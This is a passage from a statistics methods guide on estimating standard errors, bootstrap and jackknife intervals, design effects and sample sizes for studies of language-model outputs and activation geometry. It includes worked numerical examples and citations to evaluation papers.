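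Dividing the standard deviation of the three prompt averages by √3 gives a standard error of 1.73. The clustered formula gives 1.41 because it in effect divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of prompts, *K*, while the standard deviation uses *K* − 1. The clustered standard error is 18% smaller with three prompts and 1% smaller with 50.

To compare two models on the same questions, Miller applies the formula to the differences between their scores.

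### The prompt-level bootstrap

Miller considers resampling unnecessary for an average over many questions, but makes an exception for complicated estimators. Dimension estimates are complicated in this sense. For the running example, the prompt-level bootstrap works as follows:

1. compute the statistic from the original data
2. draw 50 prompts at random from the 50, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all
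3. keep all 200 chains of every prompt drawn, and include them twice if the prompt was drawn twice
4. recompute the statistic from the beginning, including any centring or correction for length
5. repeat steps 2 to 4 many times.

The standard deviation of the recomputed values estimates the standard error. The range between their 2.5% and 97.5% points is the *percentile interval*.

In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) used this design to study whether fine-tuning makes a model's answers less varied. For each of four tasks, they took 100 prompts and sampled 100 answers per prompt from the original and fine-tuned versions of three models. They resampled the prompts 2,000 times, keeping each prompt's 100 answers together, and computed the point estimates from the original data.

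One of their measures is roughly the effective number of choices a model has at each token. For Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, it fell from 3.57 to 1.76 after fine-tuning, with standard errors of 0.041 and 0.076. Another is the total uncertainty of an answer. It rose by 1.9% for stories by Qwen3-8B, but the standard error was 3.5%, so there is no good evidence of a change.

Running more replicates doesn't make up for having few prompts. If the replicates are roughly normally distributed, using 2,000 of them adds a random error of about 1/√4,000, or 1.6%, to the standard error. Sampling only 100 prompts adds about 1/√198, or 7%.

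Resampling the chains within each prompt, as well as the prompts themselves, counts the variation between chains twice, because the prompt averages already vary partly by chance in which chains were sampled. With five chains per prompt and a ρ of 0.3, a prompt average has a variance of 0.3 + 0.7/5 = 0.44. Resampling the chains adds 0.7 × (4/5)/5 = 0.112, which makes the variance about 25% too large. With 200 chains per prompt, the excess is only about 1%.

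### When a prompt is drawn twice

Resampling 50 prompts with replacement gives about 32 different prompts on average. The repeats are harmless when estimating a mean, where they only give some prompts more weight, but they are a problem for nearest-neighbour estimates because copies of a prompt have identical states and so are at distance zero from each other.

In the running example, about 37% of drawn prompts have exactly one other copy in the draw. The distance from each of their states to its nearest neighbour is then zero, so TwoNN's ratio of second to first distance is infinite. Another 26% have two or more other copies, so both distances are zero and the ratio is undefined. TwoNN's standard procedure discards the largest 10% of ratios, which removes only some of the bad values.

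Deleting the copies doesn't solve the problem, because the states of the roughly 32 remaining prompts lie farther apart than those of the original 50. The replicates also vary too little. The variance of the average over a random subset of *b* out of *K* prompts, measured around the full-sample average, is proportional to 1/*b* − 1/*K*. With 32 prompts out of 50, that is 0.011 instead of the correct 1/50 = 0.02, so the standard error would be about a quarter too small.

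Resampling whole prompts also biases estimates of linear dimension downward. The averages of 32 different prompts span at most 31 directions, so their d95 has a lower ceiling than in the original data. Pairs of states from the same prompt bias the participation ratio downward, and repeated prompts nearly double the share of such pairs. In the earlier example with a ρ of 0.5 and a true value of 100, the original estimate is about 66, but the replicates average about 1/(1/100 + 1.98/197) = 50. A percentile interval could exclude both the original estimate and the true value.

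The bootstrap still works for a nearest-neighbour estimate if the claim is about how answers to a typical prompt vary. The analyst looks for neighbours only within each prompt, computes every log ratio once from the original data, and resamples prompts along with their log ratios. Because the analyst never recomputes the distances, repeating a prompt only gives it more weight. If neighbours come from other prompts, each log ratio depends on which other prompts are in the sample, and the analyst needs a method that doesn't repeat prompts.

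### Leaving out one prompt at a time

The *jackknife* removes each prompt in turn:

1. compute the estimate θ̂ from all *K* prompts
2. remove prompt *k* with all its chains, and recompute the estimate to get θ̂₍₋ₖ₎
3. put the prompt back and do the same for every other prompt
4. calculate

variance = [(*K* − 1)/*K*] × Σₖ (θ̂₍₋ₖ₎ − θ̂)².

The square root is the standard error. The factor in front is much larger than the 1/*K* of an ordinary average because samples that differ by one prompt give very similar estimates.

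In the example with prompt averages of 12, 15 and 18, removing one prompt at a time gives overall averages of 16.5, 15 and 13.5. The squared differences from 15 sum to 4.5, so the estimated variance of the overall average is (2/3) × 4.5 = 3. The standard error is therefore 1.73, the same value that the standard deviation of the prompt averages gives.

*Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, gives this formula for regression coefficients. It also recommends showing the leave-one-out estimates in a histogram or table. Readers should know if removing one prompt lowers the estimated dimension from 12 to 8, regardless of the standard error.

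How well theory supports the jackknife depends on the statistic. *Testing the Significance of the Difference-in-Differences Coefficient via Doubly Randomised Inference* (2025) reports that Hansen showed the jackknife variance is never biased downward in linear regression, even with unequal clusters and any pattern of correlation within them. This result covers averages, since an average is the simplest linear regression. For smooth functions of averages, such as the participation ratio, standard theory supports the jackknife when there are many prompts. Neither argument covers nearest-neighbour estimates, which can change abruptly as neighbours change. For these, the jackknife avoids the problem of copies, but its accuracy needs checking on artificial data of known dimension.

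d95 is a poor fit because it is a whole number. If no single removal changes it, the jackknife standard error is zero. If one removal out of 50 changes it by 1, the standard error is 0.99, and if two do, it is 1.4.

Random choices within an estimate can inflate its jackknife standard error. Suppose the analyst picks one chain per prompt at random, computes a dimension, and averages over many picks. If the picks are drawn independently for each estimate and leave an error with a standard deviation of 0.1, that error alone produces a jackknife standard error of about 1. Using the same picks for the full sample and every leave-one-out sample removes most of this error.

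### Subsampling prompts without replacement

The analyst can also remove many prompts at once:

1. choose *b* of the *K* prompts at random, without replacement
2. compute the estimate from those prompts alone
3. repeat many times and find the average squared difference from the full-sample estimate
4. multiply the result by *b*/(*K* − *b*) to get the variance for all *K* prompts.

The factor converts 1/*b* − 1/*K*, the spread of subsample averages, into 1/*K*. With 25 of 50 prompts, the factor is 1, so half-samples need no rescaling. With 49 of 50, the factor is 49, which gives the jackknife.

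Standard theory supports subsampling under weaker conditions than the bootstrap requires. The estimate must have a stable distribution in large samples, its error must shrink at a known rate, and *b* must be large but small compared with *K*. With only 50 prompts, the last condition is hard to meet. If *b* = 10, a state's two nearest neighbours are chosen from only nine other states, so they are hardly local. If *b* = 25, the neighbours are closer, but the subsample is half the data.

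The factor in step 4 also assumes that the variance falls as 1/*K*. This is plausible for TwoNN if the states are independent and their density is locally even, but it may not hold for activations.

Half-samples have wider gaps between states, so their estimates may be systematically lower or higher than the full-sample estimate. Step 3 would count this shift as variation. To avoid that, the analyst can measure the spread around the subsamples' own average and then centre the interval on the full-sample estimate. The shift is worth reporting because it means the estimate still depends on the number of prompts.

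### A design effect for any statistic

For a statistic other than an average, the analyst can measure an *empirical design effect*, the variance under resampling of prompts divided by the variance under independent sampling of chains.

For the running example, the jackknife over prompts gives the numerator. For the denominator, the analyst shuffles all 10,000 chains into 50 groups of 200, regardless of prompt, and runs the same jackknife over these groups. Averaging the variance over several shuffles reduces the noise. The two calculations differ only in whether the chains removed together share a prompt.

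For an average, the ratio is close to 1 + (*M* − 1)ρ. For other statistics it can be much larger or smaller. Dividing 10,000 by the ratio gives the effective number of chains for that statistic. Shuffling individual states instead of chains compares the data with 3 million independent states. For d95, half-samples of prompts and half-samples of chains can replace the two jackknives.

With 50 prompts, the numerator of the design effect is uncertain. If the prompt contributions are roughly normal, the 95% interval for the true variance runs from 0.70 to 1.55 times the estimate. A measured design effect of 60 is therefore compatible with true design effects from about 42 to 93.

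Miller reports the ratio of clustered to ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks, and squaring it gives the empirical design effect.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ratio of standard errors | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 |

DROP and RACE-H both have several questions about each passage, but their design effects differ by a factor of almost eight. MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Its design effect is about 3.5, so its ρ is about (3.5 − 1)/9 = 0.28, and ten translations of a problem give about as much precision as three independent problems.

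A ratio close to 1 doesn't rule out the bias that arises when a state's nearest neighbours all share its prompt.

### Studies with few prompts

Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters, and *Cluster-Robust Inference* warns that they are sometimes much too small. The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate then tends to be too narrow, because the clustered formula divides by *K* instead of *K* − 1 and the multiplier doesn't account for uncertainty in the standard error.

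Student's *t* distribution corrects the second fault. The table gives the correct multiplier for a standard error based on *K* − 1, and the actual coverage of the usual interval (how often it contains the true average). Both values assume that the prompt averages are normally distributed and that every prompt has the same number of chains.

| Prompts | Correct multiplier | Coverage of the usual "95%" interval |
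|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.78 | 85% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 90% |
| 50 | 2.01 | 94% |

The normal approximation can do worse on right-or-wrong scores. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small benchmarks with a known true accuracy. Even with 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval covered the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. When questions came in clusters, intervals that account for clustering still covered it too rarely in small samples. Ordinary bootstrap intervals, which resample single questions, also performed poorly.

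Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model instead. It assumes that each cluster has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution with average θ, and that a second number, *d*, sets how closely the clusters agree. For chains grouped by prompt, the calculation is as follows:

1. draw 10,000 pairs of values, with θ uniform between 0 and 1 and *d* from an exponential distribution with mean 1
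2. for each pair, compute the probability of the observed number of successes for every prompt, and multiply these probabilities together
3. resample the values of θ in proportion to the products
4. report the 2.5% and 97.5% points of the resampled values.

In their clustered simulations, this was the only method with correct coverage at every sample size. But the simulations drew *d* from the same distribution the model assumes, which favours the model. Their checks with other data changed the distribution of θ but apparently not that of *d*.

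In the model, ρ equals 1/(1 + *d*), so a ρ below 0.1 requires a *d* above 9. Under the assumed distribution, the probability of that is *e*⁻⁹, or about 1 in 8,000. With few prompts and weak clustering, the interval will probably be too wide. An analyst who expects a small ρ should choose a distribution that makes small values of ρ more likely.

The model applies to yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a chain's average turning angle exceeds 90°. For the angle itself, a *t* interval computed from the prompt averages is a simple choice.

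Economists often use the *wild cluster bootstrap* when they have few clusters. It keeps every cluster in the sample and reverses the signs of all the deviations in randomly chosen clusters. To test whether an average cosine is zero, for example, the analyst gives each prompt a random sign, multiplies all its cosines by that sign, and recomputes the test statistic. The p-value is the share of sign patterns that give a statistic at least as extreme as the original.

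With five prompts, there are only 2⁵ = 32 sign patterns. Reversing all five signs gives a statistic of the same size, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, about 0.06, and no result can be significant at the 5% level.

*Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (2026) reports that the classic wild cluster bootstrap tends to perform worse with few clusters, and is unreliable when very few of them receive the treatment. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) proposes variants based on the jackknife. These methods are all for regression, so they can help with averages, differences between conditions and slopes, but a dimension estimate has no deviations whose signs the analyst could reverse.

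Even with 50 prompts, a bootstrap draw can miss a small group entirely. If only three of the prompts are logic puzzles, the chance that a draw contains none of them is (47/50)⁵⁰, or 4.5%, and such a draw can't be used to compare puzzles with other prompts. Dropping those draws can bias the variance estimate. Resampling separately within each group ensures that every draw includes puzzles, but three prompts are still a very small sample of them.

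### Resampling prompts and model runs together

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) presents the *multi-bootstrap*, a method for testing claims about a training procedure, and 25 training runs of the language model BERT that differ only in their random seeds.

With *R* runs that all answer the same *K* prompts, each replicate has three steps:

1. draw *R* runs with replacement
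2. separately draw *K* prompts with replacement, and use the same prompts for every run
3. compute the statistic from all chains for the chosen runs and prompts.

To compare two conditions on the same prompts, the analyst uses the same draw of prompts for both. If the two conditions start from the same runs, the analyst also uses the same draw of runs for both.

Sellam and colleagues applied the method to gender bias, which they measured as the correlation between the model's choices of pronoun and the share of women in each of 60 occupations. The average correlation was 0.256 when they continued training an existing model on text with swapped pronouns, and 0.192 when they trained a new model on such text from scratch.

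| What they resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Training runs only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

The evidence for a difference between the two methods is weak when the analysis includes both sources of chance. The difference would have seemed clear if the analysis had ignored the choice of occupations.

In the earlier made-up example with five runs, the standard error for new prompts and new runs was 0.16. Resampling only prompts would give about 0.08, because every replicate would contain the same five runs.

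Five runs are also few for a bootstrap. Resampling them reproduces only four fifths of the variance between runs, for the same reason that the clustered formula underestimates variance when there are few prompts. With only one run, the software will still produce an interval, but it applies only to that model.

Sellam and colleagues proved that the method works for averages and conjectured that it extends to other measures that behave like averages in large samples, which may include the participation ratio. The method doesn't help with nearest-neighbour estimates, because drawing prompts with replacement creates the same copies as before. For those estimates, the analyst can compute one estimate per run and apply the jackknife to runs and prompts separately.

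### Bias that an interval can't reveal

All these intervals measure how much an estimate varies from sample to sample. If the estimator is biased, every replicate can share that bias, and the interval will then be narrow but centered on the wrong value.

The main analysis by Cheng and colleagues used only the 100 most probable tokens at each step, which can underestimate how many choices a model has. When they repeated it with the 5,000 most probable, the value for the original Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics rose from 3.57 to 7.76, an increase of about 100 times the first estimate's standard error of 0.041. Resampling prompts could not have exposed this problem, because every replicate used the same cutoff. Their comparison was more robust, since the number of choices per token fell after fine-tuning in all 12 combinations of model and task with either cutoff.

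Resampling can sometimes reveal a problem with an estimate. For example, a drop in the participation ratio from 66 in the original data to an average of 50 in the replicates suggests that the estimate depends on the number of different prompts. But noise that makes a straight path look bent has the same effect in every replicate, so the average turning angle stays the same and its confidence interval does not reveal the error.

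## Running the power analysis

Before collecting the main data, a researcher can work out how many prompts and chains the study needs. A formula is enough for an average, but a dimension or a surface curvature calls for simulation. The order of work is the same in both cases:

1. write down the claim and the smallest difference that would matter
2. choose the unit of observation
3. run a small pilot study, or borrow data from a similar one
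4. estimate the variance between units and within them
5. compute the power for several numbers of prompts and chains
6. simulate the whole analysis if the statistic isn't an average
7. fix *K*, *M* and the analysis before collecting the main data.

Choosing the unit of observation after the power calculation can invalidate that calculation. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) studies how models edit long code files. In its pilot, the average improvement was 0.119 with a standard deviation of 0.309, so the study needed 55 paired comparisons per model. The researchers planned 72, two for each of 36 tasks. They later made the task the unit of observation, so the planned power no longer applied, and they had not calculated how many tasks they needed. For one model, the study could reliably detect only effects of at least 34.9 percentage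 points. The measured effect was 27.6 points, and the study could neither show nor rule out an effect of that size.

### The smallest difference that matters

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether two particular models differ in mean turning angle on prompts of a certain kind. They have to decide how large a difference would be worth finding, partly by considering how easily something uninteresting could produce it. For example, under the noise formula for turning angles, an 11% increase in noise variance would raise a straight path's average angle from 90° to 92°. A 2° difference between the models could therefore be real but due only to noise variance, not to the shape of the underlying paths.

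Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, warn that effects seen in pilots tend to be too large, because pilots are small and researchers follow up the ones that look interesting. They add that the smallest effect worth finding may also be larger than the true effect. A study planned to have 80% power to detect a difference of 2° has less power if the true difference is 1°.

### Two models, the same prompts

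In this example, an analyst wants to detect a 2° difference in average turning angle between two models, with 80% power at the 5% level. Each model answers the same *K* prompts with *M* chains per prompt, and the analyst computes the average turning angle of each chain. The true difference between the models varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 4°. Within each model, the averages for chains from the same prompt have a standard deviation of 10°.

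For each of the *K* prompts, the analyst averages each model's *M* chains and subtracts one model's average from the other's. Each difference has a variance of 4² + 10²/*M* + 10²/*M*, so the average difference has a standard error of √((4² + 10²/*M* + 10²/*M*)/*K*).

A result passes the 5% threshold when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 2.80 from zero. Setting 2° equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *K* gives Miller's sample-size formula:

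*K* = 2.80² × (4² + 10²/*M* + 10²/*M*) / 2².

With five chains per prompt, *K* is 7.84 × 56/4, or 110 prompts.

| Chains per prompt, each model | Prompts needed | Chains in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 424 | 848 |
| 5 | 110 | 1,100 |
| 10 | 71 | 1,420 |
| 50 | 40 | 4,000 |
| 200 | 34 | 13,600 |
| Unlimited | 32 | Unlimited |

Psychologists face the same choice between testing more people and giving each person more trials. *Power Contours* (Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues, 2020) plots power against both numbers and draws contours through designs with equal power. The rows above are points on one such contour. *Power, Dominance, and Constraint* concludes that adding people gives the greatest power.

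The last row is a limit that sampling more chains can't overcome. With 50 prompts, the smallest difference a study can detect with 80% power is 2.80 × √(16/50), or about 1.6°. If the true difference is 1°, the study's power can't exceed about 42%.

Prompt effects that both models share cancel in the difference, as with crossed model runs. Suppose the true prompt averages have a standard deviation of 8° in each model. If each model had its own set of prompts, the variances of these averages would add, and with 50 chains per prompt the variance in the formula would be 64 + 64 + 2 + 2 = 132 instead of 20. The study would then need about 260 prompts for each model instead of 40 shared ones.

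The between-prompt variance of a paired difference is the sum of the two models' variances minus twice their covariance. Here the prompt averages have a correlation of 0.875, so pairing reduces the between-prompt variance from 128 to 16. With a correlation of 0.5, pairing would only halve it, to 64.

### A correction for few prompts

With few prompts, the analyst has to replace 1.96 and 0.84 with values from Student's *t* distribution with *K* − 1 degrees of freedom. These values depend on *K*, the number the analyst is trying to find. *So you want to run an experiment, now what?* (List, Sadoff and Wagner, 2010) therefore recommends finding *K* by successive approximation.

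For unlimited chains, the calculation starts from the 32 prompts in the table. With 31 degrees of freedom, the two t values are 2.04 and 0.85, and (2.04 + 0.85)² × 16/4 = 33.4, which rounds up to 34 prompts. Repeating the calculation from 34 gives 34 again, so it stops there. The same procedure raises 40 prompts to 42 and 110 to 112.

The correction is proportionally larger in very small studies. Detecting a 5° difference with unlimited chains requires 6 prompts under the normal formula and 8 under the *t* version. Leaving the correction out of the analysis also produces too many false positives. *GYROval* (2026) puts the actual error rate of nominal 5% tests at 8–12% when there are 11 to 20 clusters.

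### More prompts or more chains

The cheapest row of the table depends on the cost of a prompt, *c*ₚ, and the cost of a chain, *c*𝒸. A study costs *K*(*c*ₚ + *Mc*𝒸). The variance of an average is [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*M*]/*K*, in units of the total variance. Multiplying the two removes *K*:

[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*M*] × (*c*ₚ + *Mc*𝒸) = ρ*c*ₚ + (1 − ρ)*c*𝒸 + *M*ρ*c*𝒸 + (1 − ρ)*c*ₚ/*M*.

Only the last two terms depend on *M*. One rises with *M*, the other falls, and their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. That happens at

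*M* = √[(*c*ₚ/*c*𝒸) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

At a ρ of 0.3, the best number of chains per prompt is about 1.5 when prompts and chains cost the same, and 4.8 when a prompt costs ten times as much as a chain. List and colleagues give this rule for experiments that sample people in groups, and point out that it doesn't depend on the budget. A researcher with more money should buy more prompts and keep the number of chains per prompt the same.

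The formula requires the ρ of the quantity being tested. In the worked case, that quantity is the difference between paired chains, one from each model. Its variance is 16 between prompts and 200 within them, so ρ is 16/216, or 0.07. The most efficient design then has 3.5 pairs per prompt if a prompt takes as many resources as a pair, and 11 if it takes ten times as many.

If each pair and each prompt takes one unit of resources, the design with 110 prompts and five pairs per prompt takes 660 units, and the design with 40 prompts and 50 pairs per prompt takes 2,040. If each prompt takes 10 units and each pair still takes one, the totals are 1,650 and 2,400, and a design with 71 prompts and ten pairs per prompt would take fewer than either, at 1,420.

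For a participation ratio, ρ² replaces ρ in the effective sample size, and the same derivation gives √[(*c*ₚ/*c*𝒸) × (1 − ρ²)/ρ²] as the best number of chains per prompt. At a ρ of 0.3, this is 3.2 chains if a prompt and a chain cost the same, and 10 if a prompt costs ten times as much. A study that estimates both an average and a participation ratio has to compromise between their best values, but the total cost changes slowly near each one. For an average with equal costs, using two chains per prompt costs at most 13% more than the best choice for any ρ from 0.1 to 0.5.

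van Breukelen and Candel (2012), in *Calculating sample sizes for cluster randomized trials*, make use of this when nobody knows ρ. They find that the design for the middle of the realistic range is efficient across the whole range. They also recommend sampling 10% more clusters to make up for the power lost when cluster sizes vary.

When prompts are free and only the total number of chains is limited, the rule gives one chain per prompt. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this for comparisons between models. *CyclicJudge* (2026) derives it for test scenarios scored by other models, and adds that once every scenario has been used, the rest of the budget should go to repeated answers.

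Someone usually has to write and check each prompt, and the model has to process it before generating any answers. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates the computing time for processing a prompt from the time for generating an answer. Its simpler rule uses a worst-case bound instead of measured variances, and the best number of answers per prompt grows as the 2/3 power of the ratio of prompt time to answer time. The square-root rule gives fewer answers per prompt when that ratio is large, and it is the better choice if a pilot has measured the variances.

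*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the variances for 16 models that each solved 99 programming problems five times. Among the 14 models with consistent settings, the median ρ for a correct solution was 0.74. Even unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. The paper estimates that a second run becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs about 3.5 times as much as a run, and that five runs are best when a new problem costs about 88 times as much.

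They still recommend two or three runs per problem, because one run per problem gives no way to estimate ρ. They scored each answer as right or wrong, at a temperature of 0.3, and about 80% of problems had the same result in all five runs. ρ could be much lower for turning angles at a higher temperature.

Lowering the temperature to reduce the number of chains needed is risky. Miller considers a true/false test in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the variance within questions but triples the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4, and only adding questions can reduce its effect on the estimate. Lowering the temperature also changes the behaviour under study.

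### Estimating the variances from a pilot

A pilot needs at least two chains per prompt from each model, and its prompts should come from the same source as those of the main study. Suppose it has 20 prompts with ten chains each. The analyst

1. computes the variance of the chains within each prompt, and averages it over prompts for each model
2. averages the chains for each prompt and model, and takes the 20 differences
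3. computes the variance of those differences
4. subtracts the part that comes from sampling only ten chains.

If the differences have a variance of 36 and the chains have a variance of 100 in each model, the between-prompt variance is 36 − 100/10 − 100/10 = 16, which is the 4² in the worked case.

The estimate is very uncertain. With 20 pilot prompts and roughly normal differences, the 95% interval for the variance of 36 runs from 20.8 to 76.8. Subtracting 20 leaves between 0.8 and 56.8 for the between-prompt part. A main study with 50 chains per prompt might therefore need anywhere from 10 to 120 prompts. With 50 pilot prompts, that range would be 18 to 79.

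One compromise is to plan for the upper end of a one-sided 80% confidence interval for the variance of the differences. In the pilot with 20 prompts, this raises the assumed variance from 36 to 49.9 and the required number of prompts from 40 to 67. The researcher can also compute and report the power for several plausible variances.

Longer pilots on the same prompts don't help much. According to *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials*, a pilot with 14 clusters and a ρ of 0.10 needs 51 people per cluster to estimate a proportion to within 10 percentage points. If ρ is 0.15, no cluster size is large enough. Zhou, Wen and colleagues also found that estimates of ρ from two or three runs on half of their problems differed from the ρ of the other half by 0.09 to 0.11 on average. Using all five runs on both halves only reduced the difference to 0.08.

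A researcher can also borrow variances from published data. The study of directness on programming problems, for example, found a ρ of 0.80 from 30 runs per problem. That figure is for one model's average and can't be used to plan a comparison of two models, which also depends on the correlation between their prompt averages. Borrowed values are safest when the original data are available, because the researcher can then compute the exact statistic the new study will test.

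If each problem has several wordings, the pilot should vary the wording too. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) used a pilot of 30 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, to divide a budget between questions, wordings and repeats. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the plan was to add all 170 remaining questions before adding any new wordings.

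### Planting a known geometry

No formula gives the power for a dimension estimate that involves centring, neighbour searches and exclusion rules. For TwoNN, a rough lower limit on the number of prompts can be calculated if each prompt supplies one chain and each model has separate prompts. The relative standard error of each estimate is about 1/√*K*, where *K* is the number of prompts per model, so distinguishing 10 dimensions from 12 with 80% power takes at least 7.84 × 2/(ln 1.2)², or about 470 prompts per model. This calculation assumes the estimates are unbiased, which is unrealistic for samples this sparse.

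Simulation can include the bias. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe the general method: generate many artificial datasets with a known effect, run the planned test on each, and count the share of results that are significant and have the right sign. For geometry, the known effect is a shape that the analyst plants in the data:

1. Choose a shape with *d* coordinates *u*₁ to *u*_d and a rule that turns coordinates into a state vector. For a flat sheet, the coordinates become the first *d* entries. For a curved one, another entry equals ½κ(*u*₁² + … + *u*_d²).
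2. Draw a position on the shape for each of the *K* prompts, with the pilot's between-prompt variance.
3. Give each of the *M* chains its own offset from the prompt's position, with the pilot's variance between chains.
4. Give each token a further offset, with the pilot's autocorrelation from one token to the next.
5. Turn all positions into state vectors and add noise with the pilot's size and directions, including any part that chains from one prompt share.
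6. Run the full pipeline exactly as on real data, from centring to the final interval.
7. Record the estimate, whether the interval contains the planted value, and whether the result meets the written criterion for the claim.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 a thousand times.
9. Compute the bias (the average estimate minus the planted value), the coverage (the share of intervals that contain it) and the detection rate (the share of results that meet the criterion).
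10. Repeat everything for other shapes and for other values of *K* and *M*.

The detection rate is the power when the claim is true of the planted shape, and the false-positive rate when it isn't. With a thousand repetitions, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points for a coverage of 95% and 1.3 points for a power of 80%. The planted value is *d* for a local dimension, and for a participation ratio it comes from the covariance matrix of the simulated states, including the noise.

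For nearest-neighbour estimates, the simulated data should match the pilot's ρ, the share of nearest neighbours that come from the same prompt, and the typical ratio of the second neighbour's distance to the first's. Matching ρ alone isn't enough, because these estimates depend on the smallest distances. If the simulated data don't match on all three, they will be easier or harder to estimate from than the real data, and the estimated power will be wrong.

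The first of two controls that every such simulation should include is a high-dimensional shape with the same clustering, autocorrelation and noise. If the pipeline can't return a high estimate for this shape, its low estimates can't support a claim of low dimension. For the participation ratio, the earlier bias formula already predicts the result. With 50 prompts and a ρ of 0.5, a true value of 500 gives an estimate of 141, so an estimate near 141 would not be evidence for a dimension below 200.

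If the analysis pools tokens from one chain, the high-dimensional control should include a random walk, because its participation ratio is misleadingly low. If the pipeline gives an estimate of "fewer than five dimensions" for both the walk and the model, it has measured slow drift.

The second control is a flat shape, which shows how often the pipeline reports curvature that isn't there. In the earlier example of three prompts on a flat surface, random offsets alone gave the fitted curvature a standard deviation of 0.24. Suppose the 200 chains from each prompt also vary around that prompt's offset with a standard deviation of 0.1. An analyst who computes the interval from chains gets a standard error of 0.1 × √(6/200), or 0.017. The resulting interval excludes zero in about 89% of repetitions, whereas the false-positive rate on a flat surface should be close to 5%.

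The simulation's results depend on its assumptions about the data. For example, testing the pipeline on a planted sheet with normally distributed noise doesn't show how it would handle a shape with branches, or a dimension that differs between kinds of problem. Good results are therefore weaker evidence than bad ones, because a pipeline that fails on simple artificial data is unlikely to work on activations.

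### Searching over many layers

A researcher who tests 32 layers at the 5% level can expect 1.6 false positives if no layer has an effect. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With a threshold of 0.05/32, the 1.96 in the sample-size formula becomes 3.16. The worked case with 50 chains per prompt then needs (3.16 + 0.84)² × 20/4, or about 80 prompts instead of 40.

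In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models that stand in for survey respondents, a single test with 100 paired observations could detect a difference as small as 0.28 standard deviations. Correcting for comparisons among all 666 pairs of the 37 models raised that minimum to 0.48 standard deviations.

A power analysis may need to correct for both clustering and multiple tests. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect a model's judgments, treats its 8,387 scores as 870 independent ones and divides the significance threshold by 22 because it runs 22 tests. It reports 80% power to detect an effect of about 0.10 standard deviations. Under the normal approximation, the detectable effect is 0.13 with that sample and threshold, and about 0.10 without the correction for 22 tests. Both are below the study's overall effect of 0.17.

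Holm's method is slightly less strict than dividing every threshold by 32. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/32, the next smallest with 0.05/31 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the expected share of false positives among the reported findings, so it is better suited to finding layers for further study than to supporting a claim about one particular layer.

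Neighbouring layers usually give similar results, so these corrections can be stricter than necessary. For paired differences, the researcher can instead multiply each prompt's differences at all layers by the same random sign, then record the largest test statistic across layers. Repeating this many times shows how large that maximum tends to be by chance. The researcher can also choose the layer on one set of prompts and test only that layer on another. In the worked case, the test would need 40 new prompts, so using another 40 to choose the layer would again bring the total to 80.

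*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that can run several of these analyses. The library takes a table with one row per item and model, and provides paired tests, bootstrap intervals that resample whole clusters, and the Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections. In a reanalysis of published benchmark scores for nine models, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons.

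The library's power function can't plan the worked case because it covers only the difference between two proportions. It has a simulation option with a setting for the difficulty two models share, which Chandrahas describes as indicative only. For turning angles, a researcher can apply the sample-size formula by hand, then use the library to test the prompt averages. The library's correction covers several subsets of a benchmark, so entering the layer as the subset should give a correction across layers.

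### Claims of no difference

A non-significant result is weak evidence that two models have the same curvature, because a small study would probably miss a real difference. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “non-significant” results*, recommend an equivalence test for such claims. The researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be unimportant, and then uses two one-sided tests to check whether the true difference is above the lower margin and below the upper one.

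An equivalence test at the 5% level checks whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margins. Suppose the margins are ±2° and the estimate is 0.5°. With 50 prompts and 50 chains per prompt, the standard error is √(20/50) ≈ 0.63°, and the interval runs from about −0.6° to 1.6°, which supports equivalence. With ten prompts, the standard error is 1.41°, and the interval runs from about −2.1° to 3.1°, so the result is inconclusive.

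If the true difference is zero, both tests succeed 80% of the time when the margin is 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.93 standard errors. With 50 chains per prompt, that requires 2.93² × 20/4 ≈ 43 prompts, slightly more than the 40 for detecting a 2° difference. But if the true difference is 1°, it is only 1° from the margin, and the study needs about 124 prompts.

The same applies to claims such as "dimension doesn't change with difficulty". An equivalence test needs an estimator that responds to real changes, so the simulation should first introduce a true difference the size of the equivalence margin. If a ceiling keeps all estimates near 45, two groups will look equivalent regardless of their true dimensions.

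### Exaggerated effects in weak studies

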